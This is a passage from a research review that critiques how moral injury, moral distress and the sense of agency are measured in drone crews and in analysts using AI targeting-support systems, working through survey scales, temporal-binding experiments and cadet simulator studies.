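| Faces the problem every shift and feels nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces it rarely and finds it unbearable | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Faces it sometimes and is fairly upset | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Faces it every shift and is slightly uneasy | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The analysts in the top two rows both score zero, but one has never had to approve an unchecked target and would hate to do so, while the other does it constantly without distress. A commander worried about moral disengagement would want to find the second analyst. If distress fades as people get used to the work, the unit's score could fall while its conduct gets worse.

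*Moral distress and moral injury among nurses in German acute inpatient care* reports on a survey with a 12-item scale that gives separate totals for frequency and intensity, each from 0 to 48. Separate totals help because an analyst with 40 for frequency and 3 for intensity would stand out. But they can hide whether the situations that occur often are the distressing ones. An analyst might rate six situations as constant but painless and the other six as unbearable but never occurring. Her totals would both be 24, the same as for a colleague who constantly faces six situations he finds unbearable and never faces the other six, which would not bother him. Multiplying frequency by intensity for each situation and adding the results gives 0 for her and 96 for him. Researchers would therefore have to keep each pair of answers, not only the totals.

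Even the pair (4, 0) does not prove numbness. The analyst may think, perhaps correctly, that 20 seconds is enough for these targets, or she may have stopped worrying after she complained and got a second checker for the queue. Someone would have to ask her why the situation doesn't bother her.

The German nurses also completed a nine-item moral injury scale for health professionals, with a cutoff of 28.5 on a range from 9 to 90. The cutoff correctly flags 89% of people with clinically relevant injury (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 63% of everyone else (its specificity). If 10 in every 100 health professionals had such an injury, the cutoff would flag about 9 of them and 33 of the other 90. Roughly four in five of those flagged would therefore not have the injury, even in the group the scale was designed for.

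### What drone crews report

The largest recent analysis of moral injury scores in American drone crews comes from the Air Force's own psychologists. Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, studied about 375 active-duty personnel who work with remotely piloted aircraft. They used three questionnaires:

- A scale of vicarious combat exposure covered 16 kinds of event seen or supported from a distance, in six groups: non-combatants, a sense of responsibility, friendly forces, enemy forces, violent acts and weapons.
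- The Moral Injury Events Scale gave an overall score and three subscores, for witnessing wrongdoing, one's own conduct and betrayal. Earlier researchers had divided the same nine items into either two or three parts.
- A scale of social support gave separate scores for support from unit members and from leaders.

Moral injury scores were related about twice as strongly to exposure as to social support. Events involving non-combatants or a sense of responsibility had the strongest relationship with the scores, especially the witnessing subscore. Support, particularly from leaders, was related mainly to lower betrayal scores.

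These results fit what some crew members say. In *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, Tanner Yackley, a former Reaper sensor operator, told the Special Operations Association of America that the aftermath of a strike was hard to watch, but that "what the people were doing to each other" stayed with him more. He had also watched men hug their wives and feed their goats before walking two compounds over to build a bomb. He mostly describes things he witnessed, which a scale limited to guilt over one's own actions would miss.

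However, the relationship between exposure and Events Scale scores is less informative than it looks. A person who reports seeing harm to non-combatants on one questionnaire is likely to report seeing something morally wrong on the other, because both answers may describe the same event. Similarly, the betrayal items include feeling betrayed by leaders, so people who say that their leaders support them will naturally score lower. Neither result shows lasting harm. An association between questionnaire scores also cannot establish that vicarious exposure is "a powerful driver" of moral injury, as Colon Rivera and colleagues call it. They acknowledge that those with the worst experiences may have been more likely to leave.

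They also tested whether support acts as a buffer, weakening the link between exposure and injury. The 16 events, two kinds of support and four moral injury scores gave 128 analyses, each with its own test of buffering. About six would be statistically significant by chance at the 5% threshold. The observed rate was two to three times higher, which would mean roughly 13 to 19 significant results. But the tests are not independent, because the same people supplied all the answers and the overall score uses the same items as the three subscores, so one fluke could appear several times. Some of the effects also did not look like buffering, since the role of support changed as exposure increased. The most useful lead is that leader support may soften the effect of events with non-combatants, which a second sample could test directly.

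Semi-structured interviews with ten members of Royal Air Force Reaper crews show more of what the scales leave out. The seven men and three women worked as pilots, sensor operators or mission intelligence coordinators. Traumatic images on screen, poor psychological preparation, intense scrutiny and unwelcome experiences of sharing all contributed to what the researchers classed as moral injury. Neither the Events Scale nor the Outcome Scale has an item on scrutiny, which could matter a great deal to operators when a system logs their every approval. The sample is too small to show how common these experiences are.

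In interviews with American Predator and Reaper aircrew, more than 20% reported both positive and negative feelings about the same event. The Outcome Scale does not measure positive feelings such as relief, so two operators could have the same shame score even if only one of them is also glad that the strike saved a patrol. Aircrew whose squadrons did not usually socialise after missions were also more than three times as likely to report a negative reaction to their first strike. This is consistent with the Air Force finding that support matters, but squadrons that socialise may differ in other ways, such as workload.

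### A simulator for "moral stress"

Researchers at the University of Zurich and the University of Notre Dame described a drone simulator, based on a video game engine, for measuring "moral stress" as people make moral choices (Christen, Villano and colleagues, 2014, *Measuring the moral impact of operating “drones” on pilots in combat*). They used the term to mean that deciding a moral dilemma may cause physiological stress and may also change, perhaps unconsciously, how people weigh values and reasons. The paper reports only pretests, which the researchers took as showing that their measures were sensitive enough.

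*Trolley dilemma in the sky* (Christen, Narvaez and colleagues, 2021) reports the full experiment, which involved 172 American university students and 75 cadets at the US Air Force Academy. In the military version, participants flew to a target and a missile launched at five suspected terrorists. Participants neither chose the target nor fired the missile. In three of the five missions, they then received a message that the five were friendly soldiers and that intelligence had misidentified them. They had ten seconds to redirect the missile, which would kill one other person instead. That person was a peer the first time, a commander the second and a family member the third. Other participants faced a similar choice while dropping water on forest fires, or a harmless one about whom to photograph.

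Participants became less willing to sacrifice one person as that person became more important to them. Among the students, willingness to sacrifice a family member fell much less in the firefighting version than in the military one. Participants who redirected the missile took longer to do so in the later missions, which Christen and colleagues interpret as a sign of emotional conflict. Overall, the cadets' choices did not differ from the students'.

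The timing measure misses many of the most interesting participants. Pressing the button was the only active choice, so everyone who let the missile continue received the maximum time, and the researchers excluded them from the timing analysis. A participant who agonised for ten seconds, one who refused on principle to kill the bystander and one who had stopped paying attention would all leave the same record. An operator who fails to stop an autonomous weapon would leave a similar one.

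The researchers also did not report any measure of moral distress or moral injury. Afterwards, they asked participants about aggression, the reasons for their choices and arguments that might justify those choices. They recorded pulse rates too, but the 2021 paper leaves those results out. The experiment shows that a victim's identity changes choices and hesitation in a simulator, but any connection between this effect and stress in serving crews is untested. The University of Notre Dame's *Remotely-Piloted Aircraft Research* mentions a later Air Force grant to study the psychological and emotional impact on pilots.

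### When a system chose the target

None of the three moral injury scales was written for AI, and their wording fits less well when a machine makes the choice. They still fit the analyst who approved a house without looking at the second video feed. He did something, or failed to do something, that violated his values, so he can answer both the Events Scale and the opening questions of the Outcome Scale. He can also agree with "I blame myself" if he does.

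The analyst who carefully checked every feed and approved a wrong address is harder to classify. She values careful checking and did it, so she might reasonably deny having violated her own moral code and score low on the Events Scale, even while lying awake over the deaths. On the Outcome Scale, she could cite someone else's conduct if a clerk had typed the wrong address, but if a program had merged two records, there may be no one else to cite.

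The supervisor of an autonomous weapon has a similar difficulty with the wording "something you failed to do." Suppose he had half a second to stop an engagement and did not. The wording literally describes this, but agreeing to it sounds like confessing to something he could not have prevented. If he answers no for that reason, a researcher who screens people by exposure would count him as unexposed and might never look at his answers about shame.

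The statements about trust also have a gap, because they cover humanity, other people and a higher power but not the targeting software or the operator's own ability to judge when it is wrong. An operator may lose trust in either while still trusting her colleagues and leaders. A new item could cover this directly, but it would be difficult to score. Maven mislabelled objects often enough in the 2024 tests that some distrust of it would be good judgement. Distrust might count as a symptom if the operator could no longer accept a correct label after checking it thoroughly.

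Finally, people can report only the events they know about. A drone crew may keep watching after the missile lands, while the user of a decision-support system may approve a target and never learn who died. If two such users contributed equally to civilian deaths but only one saw the damage report, the other would score low on these scales, and her score could rise if she later learned of the deaths.

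### Moral enmeshment

Jonathan Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, addresses such cases in *Conscientious Centaurs*. "Centaur" is military slang for a team that combines a machine's precision with a person's grasp of the situation. Alexander considers the possibility that people become bound up with what an autonomous weapon does, which he calls moral enmeshment. Some people instead expect autonomous weapons to shield personnel from the psychological burden of combat, and others fear that they will distance operators morally from the killing.

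His earlier dissertation, *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Potential of Moral Injury* (2024), describes several ways these weapons might morally injure their operators. The weapon may make the final decision to kill a person. The operator may trust it despite contradictory information, or be unable to see how it reached its decision. The operator may also try to shift moral responsibility for the decision onto the weapon.

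The last of these seems to conflict with Bandura's theory, in which displacing responsibility protects people from self-condemnation. Both could be right at different times. An operator might blame the machine on the day of the strike and feel no guilt, then decide two years later that the excuse was wrong. A questionnaire given only once could not distinguish this delayed injury from successful disengagement, because the result would depend on when the operator filled it in.

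Moral enmeshment is a hypothesis, and no scale measures it. The Outcome Scale could record shame or distrust after an autonomous attack, but could not show that closeness to the machine caused it. A fair test would compare people who supervised an autonomous weapon with people who fired a conventional one that did similar harm, measuring both groups several times. If autonomy shields operators, the supervisors should report less shame throughout. If it distances them, they should also pay less attention to the people at risk. If it enmeshes them, their shame should stay high or return, even among those who had little control. Researchers would need to measure control separately, because otherwise they could explain any level of shame after the fact.

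### The study Congress ordered

The US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 orders the Pentagon to assess how common post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, anxiety, burnout, moral injury and other mental health conditions are among drone crews. Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026) quotes the enacted wording. DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025) notes that the final bill covers analysts as well as pilots. This matters for AI-enabled targeting because analysts are the most likely users of decision-support systems. But the study concerns drone operations, so it might not include someone who approves targets from satellite images and never works with a drone.

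The study had not yet started when Army Times reported on it in January 2026. Colon Rivera and colleagues do not mention the mandate in the Air Force analysis they presented that August. Their analysis relates moral injury scores to exposure and support, but it could not meet the requirement alone because it does not estimate how many crew members have a moral injury.

Such an estimate needs a rule for deciding who counts as injured. The Events Scale has no suitable rule because it records exposure. In 2022 Litz and colleagues left the rule for the Outcome Scale to future research, and suggested combining the type of event with thresholds for symptoms and impairment. A separate paper by the Moral Injury and Distress Scale's developers covers how to identify clinically meaningful injury, but the scale's three original test groups did not include remote operators. If the Pentagon counted every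 event on the Events Scale as an injury, it could report a high prevalence among crews who are mostly well. Requiring severe impairment at work could instead produce a prevalence near zero among operators who still attend every shift.

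## How is the sense of agency measured, and does the measure work?

A fair test of Alexander's idea of moral enmeshment would need a separate measure of how much control operators felt they had. Psychologists measure this sense of agency either by asking people directly or by inferring it from how they judge a short time interval. Most of the evidence for both methods comes from students and online volunteers who pressed keys and waited for a tone or a light, though one research group has tested soldiers.

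### Asking directly

A direct rating takes a few seconds. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency*, asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how much control they had over the results of their actions. Other researchers use a slider from "No Control" to "Full Control", or ask how strongly people feel they caused something.

People can answer differently when asked whether they caused an outcome and whether they controlled it. The brain-imaging paper *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* gives the example of someone riding an unfamiliar bicycle, who knows that they are making it move but feels little control over it. An analyst who approves a target on the software's recommendation might likewise say that she caused the strike but didn't control it. Her agency score would then depend on which of the two the researcher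 asked about.

Ratings can also be biased. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* warns of demand characteristics, cues that let participants guess what the researcher hopes to hear. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) distrust ratings because people like to see themselves as effective and to protect their self-image. These concerns led researchers to look for a measure whose purpose would be hard for participants to guess.

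### Temporal binding, step by step

Patrick Haggard and colleagues first reported temporal binding, the perceived shortening of the delay between an action and its effect, in 2002. A typical experiment that asks for interval estimates goes like this:

1. The participant presses a key at a moment of their own choosing.
2. After a short delay, which varies from trial to trial, a tone sounds or a light comes on.
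3. The participant estimates the delay, either by giving a number or by reproducing the interval with key presses.
4. In a comparison condition, the participant watches similar events without causing them and estimates the delay again.
5. The researcher subtracts one average estimate from the other.

The following values are invented. An analyst uses three versions of a targeting screen, and in each, a confirmation light comes on exactly 500 milliseconds (ms) after an approval.

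| Version of the screen | Average estimate | Binding, compared with watching |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst selects the target and approves it | 420 ms | 490 − 420 = 70 ms |
| The software selects the target and the analyst approves it | 455 ms | 490 − 455 = 35 ms |
| The software selects and approves, and the analyst watches | 490 ms | 0 ms |

A researcher would conclude that the analyst's sense of agency was weaker when the software selected the target. This conclusion depends on the differences between her estimates, not their size. If she overestimated every interval by another 100 ms, the three estimates would be 520, 555 and 590 ms, and the binding would be the same. An estimate of 420 ms on its own might only mean that she is bad at judging time.

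In the original method, which *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes, participants watch a clock hand that goes round once every 2,560 ms and report where it stood when they pressed a key or heard a tone. Trials with only a key press or only a tone supply the baselines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tone makes a person place the key press 15 ms later than at baseline, and the key press makes them place the tone 50 ms earlier. The perceived interval has then shrunk by 65 ms. But Tonn, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Two faces of temporal binding*, found that the two shifts are not correlated, so the total may combine two different processes.

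### Automation in a flight simulator

Most research on automation and the sense of agency goes back to an experiment by Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of them with particular expertise in flying, supervised a simulated aircraft and steered it around other aircraft in its path. The software always detected the conflict. The researchers varied who did the rest:

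| Level of automation | Chooses the new heading | Enters it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Second | Software | Participant | Participant |
| Third | Software | Software | Participant |
| Highest | Software | Software | Software |

After a delay of 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms, a message indicated whether the manoeuvre had worked. Participants estimated this delay on a scale from zero to three seconds. After each block of nine trials, they also rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt that they had caused the manoeuvre.

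As the software took over more steps, the estimates grew longer and the ratings fell. Participants made the same final key press at the three lowest levels, so the comparison among these is the most relevant to weapon operators. Estimates still lengthened when the software chose the heading, and lengthened again when it also entered the heading. This suggests that people can lose some sense of agency over an action they still perform themselves, such as an analyst's approval of a recommendation.

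The experiment was small, and the level of automation made no significant difference at the shortest delay. At the highest level, participants timed the interval from a light and a sound instead of a key press, so that condition also differed in what they perceived. Berberian and colleagues took the average correlation of −0.84 between estimates and ratings as support for using binding to measure agency. However, they calculated the correlation separately for each person across the four levels of automation. It therefore shows that a person's estimates and ratings changed together as the software took over, but not that someone with strong binding feels more in control than a colleague with weak binding.

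*Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction* (Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes, 2021) tested a simpler task on 180 people recruited through a university's student mailing list. One group pressed a key whenever they liked to trigger a tone, another pressed it after an alert from the computer, and for a third group the computer triggered the tone. Participants then reproduced the delay before the tone, which ranged from 1,250 to 2,250 ms. On average, those who acted freely made it 29 ms too short, the alerted group 31 ms too long, and the group that only watched 84 ms too long. These differences are in the same direction as the flight simulator results, but the standard deviations of the errors were about 370 to 410 ms, far larger than the differences between the groups.

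Participants also had to remember either two or eight letters during the task. The heavier load lengthened the reproduced intervals only in the alerted group, whose average error rose from 2 ms to 61 ms. If this result is reliable, an operator who responds to prompts while busy with something else may lose more of their sense of agency than one who acts on their own initiative. Zanatto and colleagues also recommend that systems give instructions about two seconds before the user has to intervene. Their experiment doesn't support that, because it varied the delay between the key press and the tone, not between the alert and the key press.

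### Choosing to hurt someone, or being told to

The experiments closest to military work concern orders. In the 2020 study by Caspar and colleagues, two participants sat facing each other. One could press either a key marked "SHOCK", which gave the other a real, painful shock and earned the person pressing it some money, or a key marked "NO SHOCK". In some trials this person chose freely, and in others the experimenter gave an order. A tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 ms after either key was pressed, and the person who had pressed it estimated the delay. The two swapped roles halfway through. In an earlier experiment of this kind, civilians estimated the delay at an average of 367 ms when they chose freely and 426 ms when they followed orders.

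The first part of the 2020 study compared 39 civilian students with 38 first-year officer cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The students showed less binding under orders, as before, but the cadets' estimates did not differ reliably between orders and free choice. It made no difference whether a uniformed captain or a civilian scientist gave the orders. The second part compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets with about five years of training, and 27 privates who had served for a similar time. Orders reduced binding in the senior cadets but not in the junior cadets or the privates.

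Caspar and colleagues concluded that military hierarchy weakens the sense of agency even when people choose freely, and that officer training, which stresses accountability, may restore it. They called this tentative because they compared different people at different stages rather than following the same people through training. The junior cadets who stayed in the academy had shown a weaker sense of agency than those who later left, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that only cadets with a strong sense of agency stay long enough to become senior.

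The way the researchers scored the estimates creates a different difficulty. They converted each estimate *x* to a standard score,

z = (x − m) / s

where *m* is that person's average over all trials and *s* is the standard deviation of that person's estimates. This removes differences in how people use the scale, but it also removes any general tendency to give long or short estimates. Imagine a private who averages 300 ms in free choices and 310 ms under orders, and another who averages 600 and 610 ms with the same spread. Their standard scores would be identical, although the first private would seem to have much stronger binding throughout. The results therefore show that being free to choose made less difference to junior cadets and privates. They don't establish that these groups felt little agency in both conditions, because feeling a great deal of agency in both would look the same.

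Senior cadets' binding still weakened when they received orders, and under orders it did not differ significantly from that of the other groups. If training does strengthen the sense of agency, the benefit may be limited to decisions that officers make for themselves.

Caspar and colleagues also recorded the brain's early electrical response to the tone, and they interpret a larger response as fuller processing of the action's outcome. Orders reduced this response in junior cadets, whose time estimates had not changed, but had no significant effect on it in senior cadets, whose estimates had changed. The two measures therefore give opposite results for which group was more affected by orders.

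Caspar, Rovai and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in a brain scanner with 19 officer cadets and 24 civilians, who took the roles of both agent and commander. In both roles, binding was weaker under orders than in free choices. No difference between the cadets and civilians remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, which the researchers took to mean that people's daily environments have little influence on the neural basis of moral decisions. That is a strong conclusion to draw from failing to find a difference between two small groups. One of the researchers, Axel Cleeremans, added in the BIAL Foundation's *Do we feel less moral responsibility when following orders?* (2025) that these cadets had been trained to take responsibility and that people who merely carry out orders might respond differently. Many lower-ranking operators would fall into that second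 group.

In a second experiment from the same project, participants could disobey an order to shock someone. *A neuroscience approach to investigating how hierarchy influences moral behaviour*, the project's summary, reports that military participants had a weaker sense of agency when they disobeyed. Refusing to hurt a person is a plausible sign of moral engagement, so weak binding doesn't show that someone is disengaged. A targeting analyst who refused to approve a strike might show the same weak binding as a colleague who approved everything without caring.

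People who give orders do not seem to gain the agency that their subordinates lose. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, found reduced binding in both commanders and the people they commanded. With military drones in mind, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues compared commanders with intermediaries who passed an order on. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022) reports that the sense of agency did not differ between the two roles, whether a robot or a human carried out the order. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* uses cadets playing drone operators to examine how an AI's behaviour affects such decisions, which the shock tasks did not test.

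The experiment by Niu and colleagues gives a reason for caution about all of these results. In it, 27 Chinese students chose freely or followed commands to give shocks, and then heard either a pleasant or an unpleasant sound. They rated their control higher when they chose freely, whichever sound they heard. But when they followed commands, they estimated a shorter time before a pleasant sound than before an unpleasant one. A designer who replaced a harsh confirmation beep with a gentle chime might therefore increase binding without giving operators any more control.

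### Agency, or something else?

Critics accept that interval estimates often shrink, but doubt that the sense of agency is the cause. One rival explanation is that people expect causes and effects to occur close together, so they may shorten the interval between any two events they believe to be causally linked, whoever caused them. *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency* notes that binding also occurs when people watch somebody else act, and at delays of more than a second, which are probably too long for the brain's predictions about the body's movements to explain. According to *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*, recent studies have found either about as much binding without intended actions as with them, or a rather small effect of intention.

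On this account, an analyst who watches the software approve a target could show binding simply because she knows the approval makes the light come on. A new operator who doesn't yet know what a button does might show little binding, even if he feels fully responsible for pressing it.

*Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* lists other possible explanations for binding, including predictability and attention. Attention is a particular problem for the clock method. As *Intentional Binding Merely A Procedural Confound* explains, the usual baseline contains only an action or only an effect. The test condition contains both, so participants have more to attend to, and this alone could change where they think the clock hand was. Mahdinia, Lindor and colleagues (2024), in *Sense of Agency*, raise the possibility that binding reflects memory.

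Klaffehn, Sellmann and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal binding as multisensory integration*, tested whether the brain merges an action and its effect into one event, relying more on whichever signal it perceives more precisely. If so, replacing a touchscreen with a button whose press is easier to feel might change the binding score without changing what the operator can do.

Defenders of the measure can reasonably reply that binding depends on intentional action. *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies* cites a substantial body of research in which the shifts typically appeared only after voluntary actions. Causal belief may also contribute to binding without accounting for all of it. If two conditions have the same causal link, delays and signals and differ only in whether the person acted intentionally, any difference in binding is evidence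 about agency. But automation usually changes several of these at once. The lower automation levels in Berberian's simulator come close to a fair comparison, although participants who had chosen the heading themselves may also have been better at predicting whether it would work.

The other main objection is that binding often doesn't match people's own reports of their sense of agency. Dewey and Knoblich (2014) tested whether individual differences on the two kinds of measure matched, and later researchers cite their study as evidence that they don't. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* found no relationship between binding and scores on the Sense of Agency Scale, a questionnaire, in either the patients or the comparison group.

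*The obedient mind and the volitional brain* replies that some studies did find a correlation, and suggests that binding may match ratings of control or responsibility but not ratings of authorship. Unreliable scores could also hide a real correlation, which researchers can correct for. A more common reply is that binding measures an immediate feeling of agency while ratings measure a later judgment, so the two need not agree. That may be true, but it makes the measure harder to test, because if disagreement with ratings is not evidence against binding, the agreement Berberian and colleagues found is only weak evidence for it.

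### An artificial partner called Bobby

*Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) reports two online experiments in which ratings of control and binding moved in opposite directions. Participants watched a circle grow and pressed the spacebar to stop it before it turned red. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if nobody stopped it. Sometimes they worked alone, and sometimes with a partner called Bobby, a smiling avatar controlled by a simple program set to act on 30% of trials. A tone marked the moment the circle stopped, and the circle changed colour 600 to 1,250 ms later. Participants held down the spacebar to reproduce that delay, then rated their control from 1 to 100.

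The table covers the 123 people in the first analysis and the 102 in the second. The interval ratio is the reproduced delay divided by the actual delay, so a lower ratio means stronger binding.

| Measure | Alone | Bobby only observing | Bobby able to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control rating, first experiment | 69 | Not tested | 63 |
| Control rating, second experiment | 72 | 70 | 62 |
| Interval ratio, first experiment | 0.98 | Not tested | 0.91 |
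| Interval ratio, second experiment | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

People reported feeling less in control when Bobby could act, yet their binding was stronger. Le and colleagues suggest that participants pressed more deliberately with Bobby because they could choose to leave the job to the program, whereas anyone working alone had to press or lose the most points. If so, a targeting system that can act by itself might strengthen an operator's immediate feeling of agency while weakening the belief that they are in control. Evaluators could then reach opposite conclusions about the same system, depending on whether they measured only binding or only ratings of control.

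The fall in ratings is better supported than the increase in binding. Le and colleagues describe the first experiment's evidence for stronger binding as anecdotal, and combining both experiments brought it only to the conventional threshold for support. In the second experiment, binding did not differ significantly between trials where Bobby was active and trials where Bobby only observed. The researchers also had to leave out trials in which the participant did not press, and people pressed less often when Bobby could act (68% of trials against 82%, in the first experiment). In some of the missing trials, the participant probably hesitated and Bobby acted first.

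Participants were not very good at the timing task either. In the first experiment, when the actual delay rose from 600 to 1,000 ms, the average reproduced delay rose by only 80 ms. People who watched the circle stop by itself still rated their control at 32 out of 100 on average, so a rating well above the bottom of the scale does not prove that an operator had any control.

*Method matters*, another online study published in 2026, by Silver, Tatler and colleagues, casts doubt on the timing method. Different groups of participants either typed an estimate of the interval in milliseconds or reproduced it with two key presses. As the delay increased from 200 to 2,600 ms, the reproduced intervals became shorter relative to the true delay and the typed estimates became longer. The difference between estimates for events that participants caused and events they only watched also depended on the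 method and the delay. The researchers kept 136 of the 210 participants, after removing those whose answers suggested that they were not doing the task properly. They advise caution because whether a study finds an effect may depend on the method or the delays the researcher chooses.

### Comparing screens and comparing people

Even a sound measure of agency could be a poor test of an individual. An experiment detects a difference between two screens most easily when everyone responds in much the same way, but assessing individuals requires differences between people that are stable over time. If twenty analysts all showed between 68 and 72 ms less binding with a new screen, the effect of the screen would be clear, but the analysts would differ too little for a useful ranking.

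de Azevedo, Buehner and Cravo (2023), in *A comparison of temporal binding across different tasks*, a conference poster, tested this directly. They gave 57 people four timing tasks in two sessions, and another 46 people the same tasks in six sessions. Three of the four tasks produced binding in both experiments. To judge score reliability, the researchers used the intraclass correlation,

ICC = V(people) / (V(people) + V(sessions) + V(error))

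where V stands for variance, the amount of variation from each source. A value of 1 would mean that all the variation came from lasting differences between people. Scores were fairly consistent within a session, but the best task in the first experiment reached only 0.54 between sessions, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.70.

A coefficient of 0.54 leaves much uncertainty about any one person's score. Suppose binding scores among analysts have a standard deviation of 60 ms, an invented figure. The typical error in one score is then 60 × √(1 − 0.54), or about 41 ms, so a 95% range extends roughly 80 ms either way. An analyst who scored 70 ms on Monday could have a long-term average anywhere from −10 to 150 ms. That range is too wide for a commander to use her score to decide whether she is fit for duty.

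Averaging sessions helps, as adding items to a questionnaire does. When de Azevedo and colleagues combined sessions in sets of three, the coefficients rose above 0.7 for every task. This suggests some lasting differences between people, though not necessarily in agency. Only the estimation and reproduction tasks correlated with each other, at 0.53 in one experiment and 0.68 in the other. An operator could therefore rank high on one binding task and low on another, however many sessions the researcher averaged.

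Temporal binding is more defensible for comparing conditions. A researcher could test two versions of an approval screen on the same operators, with the same delays, sounds and buttons, and collect ratings of control alongside the time estimates. If both measures were lower with one version, the researcher would have good reason to examine its design more closely. If the measures disagreed, as they did with Bobby, the researcher would have to decide whether the immediate feeling or the later judgment mattered more before saying which version gave operators more agency. None of the experiments here tested serving weapon operators at work, so such a comparison would also have to show that the method works on them.

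### When the effect comes minutes later

All of these experiments used delays of less than three seconds. An operator may approve a target and wait many minutes for the strike, or never see it. *Intentional Binding of Two Effects* reports that when one action caused two tones, people bound the first more strongly than the second, apparently because the second came after a longer delay. But Berberian and colleagues found an effect of automation at 1,500 and 2,250 ms and not at 750 ms, so binding does not simply fade with time. None of these results supports using the method for delays of minutes.

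Long delays also create a practical problem. An analyst asked to judge a delay of 12 minutes would count, look at a clock or remember how long strikes usually take, and would probably round the answer. Rounding by one minute would introduce an error more than 800 times as large as the 70 ms effect in the earlier example.

A researcher could instead measure binding to something immediate, such as the light that confirms an approval. In Caspar's experiments, the tone and any shock came at the same moment, so a judgment about the tone was at least closely tied to the harm. A confirmation light comes on before a distant missile hits, so an operator might feel strong agency over the light and none over the explosion. Direct ratings have faults, but they can refer to the strike itself. A researcher could ask for one at the moment of approval and another after the operator has seen the damage report.

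## What happens to judgment and felt responsibility when an AI advises or acts?

Researchers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy have studied cadets and, in one experiment, some officers as they made simulated attack decisions with the help of software. They collected direct ratings of responsibility and, in some cases, measured temporal binding. Other researchers have tested American and Australian officer trainees and members of the public. All of the harm was imaginary, but these experiments resemble an analyst's decision to accept or reject a machine's proposal more closely than the shock and tone tasks do.

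### Help on a radar grid

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, tested 31 third- and fourth-year cadets who had studied the law of armed conflict. Each cadet played a drone operator watching a radar display made up of a grid of 2,500 cells. On the grid, 100 light grey cells each stood for ten allied soldiers, and in two thirds of trials a white cell marked an enemy. Cadets pressed one key to attack and another to hold fire.

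An enemy left alone would kill five allies. An attack would kill the enemy but might also kill allies nearby, with a probability that fell from 50% in the ring of cells next to the enemy to 10% in the fifth ring. In the morally difficult trials, 10, 20 or 30 allies stood in one of these rings. The expected loss from attacking was therefore

L = np

where n is the number of allies in the ring and p is the probability of killing them. With 20 allies at 30%, L is 6, so holding fire would cost fewer lives on average. With 20 allies at 20%, L is 4, so attacking would. The remaining trials were easy controls, with either no allies near the enemy or no enemy at all.

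Each cadet completed 45 trials with each of three kinds of help:

- The basic display outlined the danger zone around the enemy when the cadet clicked on it.
- The processed-information display added a 12-step colour scale, from yellow to red, for the risk to allies from an attack.
- The recommendation display had no colour scale but highlighted "yes" or "no", according to which choice had the lower expected loss. The researchers did not tell cadets how the system worked this out.

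After each decision, cadets heard a tone and estimated the delay before it, as a measure of temporal binding. After each block of 45 trials, they rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely).

Average felt responsibility was 84 with the basic display, 72 with the colour scale and 59 with the recommendation. The effect size, partial eta squared, was 0.36. It is calculated as

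η² = V(help) / (V(help) + V(error))

where V(help) is the variation linked to the kind of help and V(error) is what remains after the analysis has set aside stable differences between cadets. The fall from the colour scale to the recommendation was not statistically significant, but the fall from the basic display to the colour scale was. The scale recommended nothing. It only made the risk easier to see, which is the kind of transparency that people often hope will keep operators engaged.

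The method section does not mention varying the order of the three displays. If every cadet saw them in the same order, boredom could also have lowered the ratings.

The kind of help had no significant effect on how often cadets attacked (η² = 0.09, p = 0.07), but this is weak evidence about whether they relied on the system. Of the 15 difficult situations, attacking had the lower expected loss in seven, holding fire did in another seven, and the two were equal in one. A cadet who followed every recommendation would therefore have attacked about half the time, as would one who ignored the system and guessed. Cadets actually attacked 54% of the time, and that rate could have stayed the same even if the recommendations had changed many individual decisions.

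A better test is how often cadets chose the option with the lower expected loss. They did so in 94.1% of trials with the basic display, 92.6% with the colour scale and 95.8% with the recommendation (η² = 0.24). Only the difference between the colour scale and the recommendation was significant. Salatino and colleagues conclude that the system changed cadets' moral choices, but these percentages include both easy and difficult trials. The recommendation was also always arithmetically right, so we can't tell whether cadets deferred to the system or used it to correct miscalculations. By this standard, cadets felt least responsible when their choices were best, so a low responsibility rating is not evidence of poor judgment.

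Cadets averaged 4.6 seconds on the difficult trials and 2.3 seconds when an attack carried no risk. The researchers interpret the extra time as hesitation over a moral conflict. But the difficult trials also required cadets to weigh a number against a probability, which takes time whatever is at stake. A version in which the grey cells stood for gambling chips would show how much of the delay came from the moral conflict.

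Binding did not change significantly with the kind of help (η² = 0.02), although Berberian and colleagues had found in a flight simulator that it weakened as the software took over more steps. Contrary to the study's hypothesis, binding was weaker in the difficult trials than in the easy ones (η² = 0.21). Cadets underestimated the delay by an average of 119 milliseconds in the difficult trials and about 146 in the easy ones. Critics dispute whether binding measures agency, and *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* reports that it did when two people worked together but not when a person worked with a computer.

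### Pushy advice and short deadlines

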